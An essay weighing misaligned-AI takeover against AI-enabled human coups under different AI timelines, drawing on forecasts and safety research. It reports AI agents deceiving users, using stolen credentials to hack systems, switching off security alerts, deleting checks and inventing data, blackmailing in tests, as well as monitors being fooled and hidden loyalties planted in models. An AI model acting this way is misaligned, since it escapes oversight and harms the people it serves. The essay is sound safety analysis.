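# How AI timelines change the balance between the risk of misaligned AI and the risk of a human power grab

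## The two dangers, and what an AI timeline forecasts

Many people who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two ways it could end human self-government. One is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers and users did not intend seize control from humanity. The other is a human power grab, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize or keep power illegitimately. A sudden power grab of this kind is called an AI-enabled coup.

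Whether misaligned AI or a human power grab deserves more attention may depend on when AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research. That might happen in two years, while most governments are still learning what the technology does, or in twenty, after new laws and more safety research. People who have thought hard about this disagree on whether the two dangers rank in the same order in both cases. Knowing the answer would help people decide where to donate or what career to pursue.

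### How the two dangers compare

The paths to the two outcomes are nearly the same:

1. A company or government builds AI systems that surpass top human experts in the skills that decide who holds power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.
2. Those systems serve the wrong master. In an AI takeover they are misaligned, which means that they pursue goals nobody intended. In a power grab they obey a company chief, a head of state or a general who has no right to that much power.
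3. The systems use their skills to take control, either for themselves or for the person they obey.

The two dangers differ only at step two. A technique that made AI systems reliably follow their operator's instructions would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, but it would also give a would-be dictator a better tool. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace those people, and insiders could build secret loyalties into the systems or keep the strongest systems to themselves. The two dangers can also occur together, since a leader might attempt a coup with AI systems that turn out to have goals of their own.

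Seizing one country falls well short of ruling the world, so Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill use a much stricter measure in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note about when efforts to make AI go well do the most good. They count an outcome as extreme power concentration if fewer than 20 people control approximately all of the world's resources. A group that had seized one country could reach that outcome through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Misaligned AI systems could also hold such a lead.

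### Timeline and takeoff

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Leaving the level unstated causes a lot of confusion. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several things people may be timing: the arrival of an AI system with some particular capability, the first big effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. Two people who both say "five years" may therefore be forecasting different events.

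The most important milestone for comparing the two dangers is fully automated AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without human researchers. From then on, each improvement in AI could help produce the next. How fast AI would improve after that milestone is a separate question from when it arrives. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It is called fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years.

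The date when AI systems automate research and the speed of progress afterward could vary independently. AI systems could automate research in 2028 and then improve slowly for a decade because they need more chips and experiments, or they could automate it only in 2040 and make the same progress within the year. But most forecasters expect early arrival to go with a fast takeoff. Many claims about short timelines are therefore really about speed, and would be much weaker if AI arrived early and then improved slowly.

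### Three senses of "more pressing"

One danger can be more pressing than another because it is more likely, because its outcome would be worse, or because effort now would do more to reduce it. These reasons can favor different dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a power grab has a 5% chance and would destroy half of it. Suppose also that a research team could cut the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, because many people already work on it, and the chance of a power grab by 0.3 points, because hardly anyone does. In expectation, the team would save 0.1 × 1 = 0.1% of the future's value by working on takeover and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15% by working on power grabs. It should therefore work on power grabs, even though takeover is both more likely and worse.

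The arrival date can move every one of those numbers, and it need not move them in the same direction.

Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, distinguish the probability of an arrival date from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that date is right. Suppose an hour of work does twice as much good if AI arrives in 2027 as it does if AI arrives in 2035, but 2035 is three times as likely. An hour spent preparing for 2035 then does more expected good. Someone who accepts that short timelines make one danger more pressing can therefore reasonably work on the other danger if they think short timelines are improbable.

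### Three arrival dates

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In January 2026 they sketched a world to go with each date, so "current" in the table means as of that month.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely a current front-running lab in the United States | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China; newer companies or a government project may have passed the current labs | China and the United States about equally likely |
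| AI in the wider world | Limited use by governments and by industries other than software | A decade of AI at the current level or better spreading through the economy | Deep integration for some time already |
| Speed after automation | Rapid gains, mostly from better software | Probably slower than in the 2027 case | Slower again, perhaps with a long spell of human-level AI labour to draw on |
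| Preparation | No major US government spending on AI safety research, no binding international agreements; safety groups have more money than they can spend in time | Institutions that know AI and can adopt new systems more easily | Twenty more years of strategy and savings for the safety field, but perhaps few good places left to spend the money |

The rows that matter most for the two dangers are speed and leadership. Rapid progress in a single American lab raises the chance that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, and a Chinese lead changes which government that would be. These are judgements about what is plausible, and Forethought labels the exercise a rough research note. The 2035 column in particular covers quite different worlds, because AI might get there after a slump in which current methods hit their limits, or after ten years of steady but slower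 progress.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The forecasts that people in this debate cite most come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered that year the most likely one, though their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. Those medians moved later still for a while, then moved earlier again. By April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

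In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the same milestone again. They call it the Automated Coder: an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This falls short of fully automated research, which also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running. They used three methods:

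- **Time horizon.** METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a coding task AI can complete, counted in the hours a human professional would need. The forecasters extend that trend. The weakness is that nobody knows what length of task would amount to an Automated Coder.
- **Revenue.** They extend the relation between AI capability and the leading developer's income, then guess what that income would be when the milestone arrives.
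- **Uplift.** They extend the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and they give this method the most weight.

The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months instead. Plug that in and the answer moves to late 2027. (The AI Futures Project suspects that employees overstate how much AI helps them.)

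The agreement between the three methods' dates supports the forecast less than it seems to, because all three feed one underlying model of AI progress, and the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted what they already believed. Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. Brendan Halstead, another of the three forecasters, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder, the easier milestone, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. So even in a group known for short timelines, one member saw a 20% chance that automated coding would not arrive by 2035.

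They also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

All of these dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A law, a treaty or a voluntary pause could delay arrival by years, and that would not mean the forecast was wrong.

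On 10 November, less than three months after the August forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI, which is close to fully automated research. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

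METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. It put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, and their August model, on its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they refitted the model to the new figure, they got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not settle why the model had been so wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about its new output. They also describe the AI-driven speed-up as five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That comparison covers one quantity, whereas the 70 to 90% figure from August averaged over many.

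Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, has an older and more cautious forecast. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in spring 2026, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He had seen AI systems complete projects that would take people months or years, provided the systems could easily check their own work. His estimate was no higher because the systems had poor judgement on tasks without an easy check, and that judgement was improving more slowly.

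Greenblatt's median forecast for a slightly weaker milestone was early 2031. At that point, a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. If that milestone comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects AI that beats top human experts at essentially all remote work about 1.75 years later, or sooner if the first milestone comes early. These forecasts predate METR's November report.

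Some readers of that report did not fully agree with the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole method. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies, where the work is messier than in benchmarks and the tasks AI can finish are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

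This is a serious objection, because METR's estimate of a doubled pace is based on scores from well-specified tests, and Naam thinks AI looks better on that kind of work than it is. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company whose speed-up changed the forecasters' minds. It is quite possible that Anthropic has sped up a lot and that the benchmarks still overstate the abilities of every company's AI.

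Rob Wiblin gave older reasons for taking later dates seriously in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July. He called fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would not arrive until the mid-2030s. He argued that nobody knows how wide a range of skills the job requires, or how far training on checkable tasks such as coding carries over to messier ones. He also raised the possibility that AI automates research on schedule but progress then stalls for lack of computing power, which would lengthen the takeoff without changing the timeline.

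Past forecasts, however, have mostly been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. A long timeline isn't more likely to be right just because it sounds more sober.

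The 2027 case is now about a year away, down from nearly two when Taylor and MacAskill wrote about it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety field still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years off than a few months. Anyone planning for 2027 has to work with the researchers, laws and companies that already exist, since a student recruited this winter will probably still be in training at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz warns that it is also a mistake to assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback if it takes longer.

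## The view that short timelines make misaligned AI the more pressing danger

Many people who expect AI systems to automate AI research within a few years think misaligned AI deserves most of the attention. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and finding out will probably take years.
2. If AI systems automate AI research soon, those years won't be available. Abilities may also rise so fast that current safety methods stop working.
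3. Only people who already know the field can do much before then, so each of them matters more than a new researcher would in 2040.
4. Those people should therefore work on preventing an AI takeover.

The weakest step in this argument is the conclusion that misaligned AI is the more pressing danger, since short timelines might raise the risk of a human power grab just as much. But the claims about AI takeover need checking first, and a good deal of evidence about them came out in 2026.

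### Why less time would mean more risk

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is hard to rush because researchers learn much of what they know from failures in finished models. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. It trained a later model, Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test, and the blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had improved the training. Anthropic therefore needed more than one attempt to fix a failure it already knew how to measure. If AI systems had been producing a new generation every few weeks, Anthropic would have been fixing a model that was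 no longer in use.

People already struggle to check the work of the best AI systems, so developers plan to use AI to do it. An older, weaker model that they have good reason to trust would watch a newer, stronger one. The weaker model can read the stronger one's work for signs of sabotage, grade its answers during training, fix security holes before the stronger model can use them, and help with alignment research. Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, regard these as the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover, but expect them to work less well if abilities rise quickly. Most forecasters think a rapid rise is more likely if advanced AI arrives early. If abilities jump, the best trusted model could be unable to check the newest one, much as a good undergraduate can check a graduate student's proof but probably not a leading mathematician's.

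METR's *Progress Report* (2026) illustrates how much monitoring depends on the monitor being able to follow what the AI is doing. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought the monitors would be very hard for them to beat.

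That was in the spring, and the written reasoning has since become less useful. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found a similar decline in the usefulness of written reasoning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

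Short timelines also limit who can help. In Taylor and MacAskill's scenario where AI arrives in 2027, safety groups can't spend their money fast enough because new organizations take time to start and new researchers take time to train, so the work falls to people who already understand the problem. If AI arrives in 2045, governments and philanthropists will have had twenty years to notice the danger and may deal with it without any one person's help. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that efforts against AI takeover do the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. They think researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the early end of that range, and donors on the late end. An hour of a researcher's early work may therefore count for more on a short timeline, but a donated dollar probably doesn't.

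Paul Christiano has the most alarming recent version of this view. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly 50%. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk of a takeover in that year was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers went at full speed. Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.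 The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving themselves.

Christiano acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and they depend heavily on the timeline. They imply that if superintelligence arrives within the year, the chance of a takeover is about a third or more. Someone who agreed with that but gave superintelligence only a 3% chance of arriving so soon would put the one-year risk at about 1%. Most of the disagreement about next year's risk is about when superintelligence will arrive.

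### Greenblatt's case for planning around short timelines

In March 2026 Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines even though they can't be sure of them. He was commenting on an essay that urged people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. He agreed with many of its points but thought effort does more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on that case and a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. He also thought that short timelines are riskier and that most efforts achieve more where the risk is higher. He added that people tend to think more clearly about things that are close at hand.

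He then argued that short timelines are likely enough to plan around. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, or by about September 2028, and a 50% chance within five years. These estimates were close to his own view before deferring to other experts. Deferring would move his median somewhat later but also raise his probability of very short timelines.

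In posts from October 2025, Greenblatt (2025) lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation before 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because GPT-5 was slightly below trend and progress that year had not been fast. By the following spring he had nearly doubled it. Anyone choosing projects to match each estimate would have changed course twice in little more than a year.

Greenblatt argues that work aimed at short timelines is still useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines helps less if AI comes early. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2031. A project aimed at the early case does 1 unit of good if AI comes early and 0.6 if it comes late, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A project aimed at the late case does only 0.2 units if AI comes early, so to match 0.8 it would have to do 1.4 units if AI comes late,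 40% more than the early project does in its best case. The early project's advantage would disappear if the two projects were equally useful in the cases they weren't aimed at.

So it matters whether Greenblatt is right about transfer, which he offers as an impression of how things have gone in practice. His claim is plausible for research on monitoring AI systems, which will be useful whenever those systems arrive, but less so for a rushed law written around the companies that happen to lead in 2027. Planning for early arrival can also do harm. A company that expects AI soon may decide to take the lead so that it can make the technology safe itself, and the extra competition then brings AI sooner for everyone.

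The counterargument Greenblatt is most sympathetic to is that a large share of the work should go to improving the future if no AI takeover happens, and that this work does more good on longer timelines. He currently accepts neither claim, but says he is very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill count preventing AI-enabled coups as this kind of work, so Greenblatt's reasoning favors work on misalignment over work on power grabs only if he is right to reject at least part of the counterargument.

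Oscar Delaney reaches a similar but milder conclusion in *What timelines to act on*. He finds the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines "a bit stronger" and suggests planning for the date by which AI has about a 30% chance of arriving. He thinks people inside AI companies and in key government jobs should plan for still earlier dates, and high-school students for later ones. Greenblatt also told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the safety community had spent too much effort on optimistic scenarios. He thinks desperate, badly prepared scenarios deserve more attention because they contain much of the risk.

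Another objection is that long research projects are still worth starting if timelines are short. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to the first AIs capable of research, which would then have more good ideas to choose from. Anthropic has already had AI agents look for ways to fix ten alignment failures and called the results "early positive signals", but it did not test whether the fixes survive a lot of further training on other tasks. If AI can do alignment research as quickly as other AI research, alignment may not take years of calendar time, though people would need to trust the AI's answers about how to make AI trustworthy.

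### How well aligned are current systems?

In early 2026, METR did the broadest study of this for its first Frontier Risk Report. It got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected cases of misbehavior from public documents, the companies and its own tests.

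METR concluded that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company tried hard to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

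The agents' goals are more reassuring. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but they did so to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Agents later did worse things, apparently for similar reasons. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intruder in its systems. OpenAI later said the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, and Meta and Google disclosed hacks by their own models. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers'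 safety concerns.

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face case followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. The agents were being tested and ended up in control of the computers running the test. In Christiano's view, they mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and the idea that humans were obstacles to overcome. That is a big difference, but perhaps nobody should rely on it.

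OpenAI has published smaller cases too. In one, a user told an in-house agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and switched off security alerts. OpenAI also uses AI agents to provoke misbehavior in the models it is testing. A Japanese summary of OpenAI's account by HeadTopics describes models that used someone else's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that were holding up the work, and invented substitute data without telling the user. These audits can't measure how often this behavior occurs in normal use.

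OpenAI is not alone in this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers.

### How much training can fix

Kutasov and colleagues did the most detailed public experiments on how far training can correct this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Three staged tests gave the model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time.

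They first tried the obvious fix of training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This cut the rate only to 15%. When they changed the transcripts so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then wrote training conversations that were less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped that rewrite,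 the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no special training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. A smaller model kept its gains from this sort of training when it was trained further.

The researchers made these big improvements within about a year of publishing the original failure, which is a reason to doubt that every alignment problem needs many years. But the tests used fictional scenarios, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Many of the 2026 incidents look like that kind of problem. The researchers also write that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved.

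Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the Sonnet 4.5 episode better than the success with ethical advice. The two accounts are compatible, since a training method can carry over from advice to blackmail tests and still fail in a long job with real tools. But Lindsey had seen newer models, so the 2025 results may no longer hold.

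Some of the newest results are more encouraging, with Anthropic's automated misalignment scores falling as its models get bigger, as its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed out on December 4. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. If that trend is real, it is evidence against the idea that stronger AI is naturally harder to align. Kaplan warned, though, that the bigger models are also more aware of being tested.

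A common worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test, but there is some evidence that tests are still useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. Surprisingly, those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The scores are therefore probably still good for ranking models, though they shouldn't be read as the true rate of misbehavior.

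### Whether human text gives alignment a head start

Taylor and MacAskill think the best reason early arrival could be safer is that current models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they understand human values well before anyone tries to make them behave. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games would lack that understanding, and training it to care about people seems much harder. If AI arrives by 2027, it will almost certainly come from the current approach. By 2045, developers may have replaced it with something stranger.

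The work on Claude partly supports this. A few million words of good advice could change the model's behavior so much only because it already understood the advice. But human writing also includes plenty of science fiction about murderous computers. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Learning from human text therefore gives a model examples of villainous AIs as well as human values.

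A bigger problem is that less of a model's ability now comes from human text. After training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan noted that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than better text prediction, and Kaplan gives reinforcement learning as a way to get such gains. He also warned that flawed rewards can directly teach agents to chase scores. Christiano's main explanation for why AI might turn on people is also that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

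Taylor and MacAskill take the head start seriously but still think it quite likely that the risk of AI takeover is lower on longer timelines. That seems right, as long as models' abilities continue to depend less and less on human text. If progress came from bigger text-trained models again, the case for early arrival would be stronger.

### Barak's bounded misalignment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees more fundamentally with the takeover argument. In July 2026, in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argued that current AI systems fail in a limited way he calls "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of its instructions and miss the point, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. But in his view it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working toward an unrelated goal.

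If that's true, an AI agent and an AI monitor with different instructions won't conspire, because they share no secret goal. Companies can then use a monitor that is as strong as the agent or stronger, which makes a jump in ability less of a problem. Adding monitors also helps, unless they are all conspiring. If each one catches a given act of sabotage half the time, and they make their mistakes independently, all five of a group of five will miss it only about 3% of the time.

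Independence is a strong assumption, however. Two copies of one model can have the same blind spot without colluding, and then the fifth monitor adds much less than the second. Companies could reduce this problem by using monitors from different developers.

As evidence that ability alone doesn't produce scheming, Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, with summarized reasoning that ran to 125 pages. The model could clearly carry out a long plan, and Barak sees no sign that models like it are following secret ones. He admits that he doesn't precisely define bounded misalignment or prove that it describes current models. He also doesn't claim that it will last, but he thinks careful monitoring would reveal a change.

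The incidents since July mostly fit Barak's description. The agent that switched off security alerts was following an instruction too broadly, and METR found no real-world attempts to seize long-term power. Many people who expect disaster agree with him about the present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

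Barak imagines AI systems that continuously improve themselves. He expects their misalignment to grow or shrink as they improve, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. If each generation passes on 90% of its misalignment to the next, about a third is left after ten generations. If each passes on 110%, there is 2.6 times as much as at the start. Barak is optimistic that companies can make misalignment shrink, and thinks this will take effort and money more than new discoveries, but he says it could grow instead.

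Timelines matter here even if Barak is right about everything else, because the difference between 90% and 110% is hard to measure over one generation. If ten generations take five years, there's time to find out which it is and change course, but there may not be if they take six months.

### What evidence would settle the question

Evidence that an agent pursued the same hidden goal across unrelated jobs, outside any staged test, would count heavily against Barak's view. So would evidence that agents cover for each other. OpenAI already tests whether its agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, and a company could go further by planting sabotage in an agent's work and counting how often AI monitors report it. If five monitors catch little more than one does, they either share blind spots or are cooperating. Replacing some of them with another company's model would help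 show which.

Evidence in Barak's favor is harder to collect, because a model that schemed well enough would look just like a model that didn't scheme. Barak acknowledges that some people think this has already happened. He proposes monitoring models throughout training, so that people have a chance to catch scheming while the models are still bad at it. Lindsey's team is trying to get around the problem by inspecting a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. The more reliably those methods detect hidden aims that researchers have deliberately planted, the more it would mean if they found none in other models.

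The most useful test of the claim that alignment needs years would be to apply fixes like those of Kutasov and colleagues to the newest models, train the models heavily with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and then see how they behave in real work. Success across several generations would weaken the case for treating misaligned AI as the main danger on short timelines, while repeated failure would strengthen it, particularly if AI systems working on the problem did no better than human researchers. A company could run the test on one model in a few months. Comparing several generations could easily take until 2028, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that can replace top human researchers in 2027.

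## The view that short timelines make human power grabs the more pressing danger

Even if companies solve alignment by 2028, the people in charge will still have to decide what goals to give their AI. If AI advances as fast as the forecasts suggest, those people will probably be a few executives and officials, with hardly any law or outside inspection to hold them back, which alignment research alone can't fix.

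Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for worrying about human power grabs. They argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. They think safeguards have to be ready by the time AI can give real help with a coup, and a shorter timeline makes that harder. But they don't claim that short timelines make power grabs a more pressing danger than misaligned AI.

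### What protects countries from coups today

Rulers need the cooperation of people who can refuse it, which protects some countries much better than others. Armies and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so a plotter's main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. This is why plotters capture radio stations. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their comrades think. The new rulers then need the rest of society to cooperate, and they may not get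 it. One military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back.

AI could remove the need for cooperation at both stages. Davidson thinks the big change will come when AI and robots can fully replace people. A leader whose officers use AI still needs the officers, but a leader with an AI army doesn't. Strikes also lose their force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of a military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

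An elected leader can also seize power without soldiers storming buildings, by removing the checks on the office one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. In such an executive coup, the leader still needs supporters and has to give them reasons that sound legitimate, but wouldn't need to give reasons to obedient AI officials.

Davidson's team at Forethought thinks three things would make coups much easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that someone builds into AI during development, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. A short timeline affects each differently.

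### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Davidson describes how a president could get an obedient robot army by asking for one. In this scenario, the United States is rushing AI into its military during a confrontation with China. The president argues that the robots should answer to the commander-in-chief, as the army does. Critics point out that this would make a coup easy, but the president wins the argument, having a lot of political power and an emergency to invoke.

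Davidson thinks this would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but isn't confident that it would be illegal, because the Constitution's writers didn't have robot armies in mind. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. If that arrangement carries over to AI that replaces soldiers, there may be nobody left to refuse an illegal order. It's also hard to specify what the AI should do instead. A president and a court may both say the law is on their side, and the AI may not know enough to judge between them.

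On a short timeline, legislators would have to set rules for military AI and robots within a year or two, perhaps during the crisis that made the military want robots. With ten or twenty years, they could require several officials to approve major orders and make the military buy its AI from several suppliers. But a long timeline also gives armies longer to buy robots. A president in 2027 might have better AI than anyone has ever had but almost no robot soldiers to run it on. The danger of a power grab using robot soldiers could therefore grow for some years as timelines lengthen, unless legislators pass safeguards before armies have many robots.

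### Hidden loyalties

The head of a company has no right to command the army, so one who wanted to would have to do it secretly. In a scenario Forethought describes, the head replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the head. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the AI that the military has bought is loyal to the head too. The military would test the AI, but by then the AI could have put a lot of effort into passing the tests.

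Planting a hidden loyalty in an AI would be very hard today, because it takes so much technical work that many people would be in a position to notice. Automating AI research removes those people. If that happens in 2027, companies may lose their potential whistleblowers before anyone has reliable tests for hidden goals. More time would let researchers develop such tests, and let governments require that independent auditors see a model's training data, code and internal workings. The methods Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses to inspect a model's internal activity might also help, since they could reveal a hidden goal whether or not a person put it there.

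Davidson admitted to AXRP that the plan could easily go wrong. Someone could run a better test on a saved copy of the model five years later and expose the plot. The loyalty would also have to carry over into hundreds of specialized military systems. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a chief might also be deterred because an AI taught to hide a goal could be hiding one of its own. Davidson replied that the chief could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests in reserve. But he agreed that companies worried about misalignment would be slower to push their AI into the military, and that this gives some hope.

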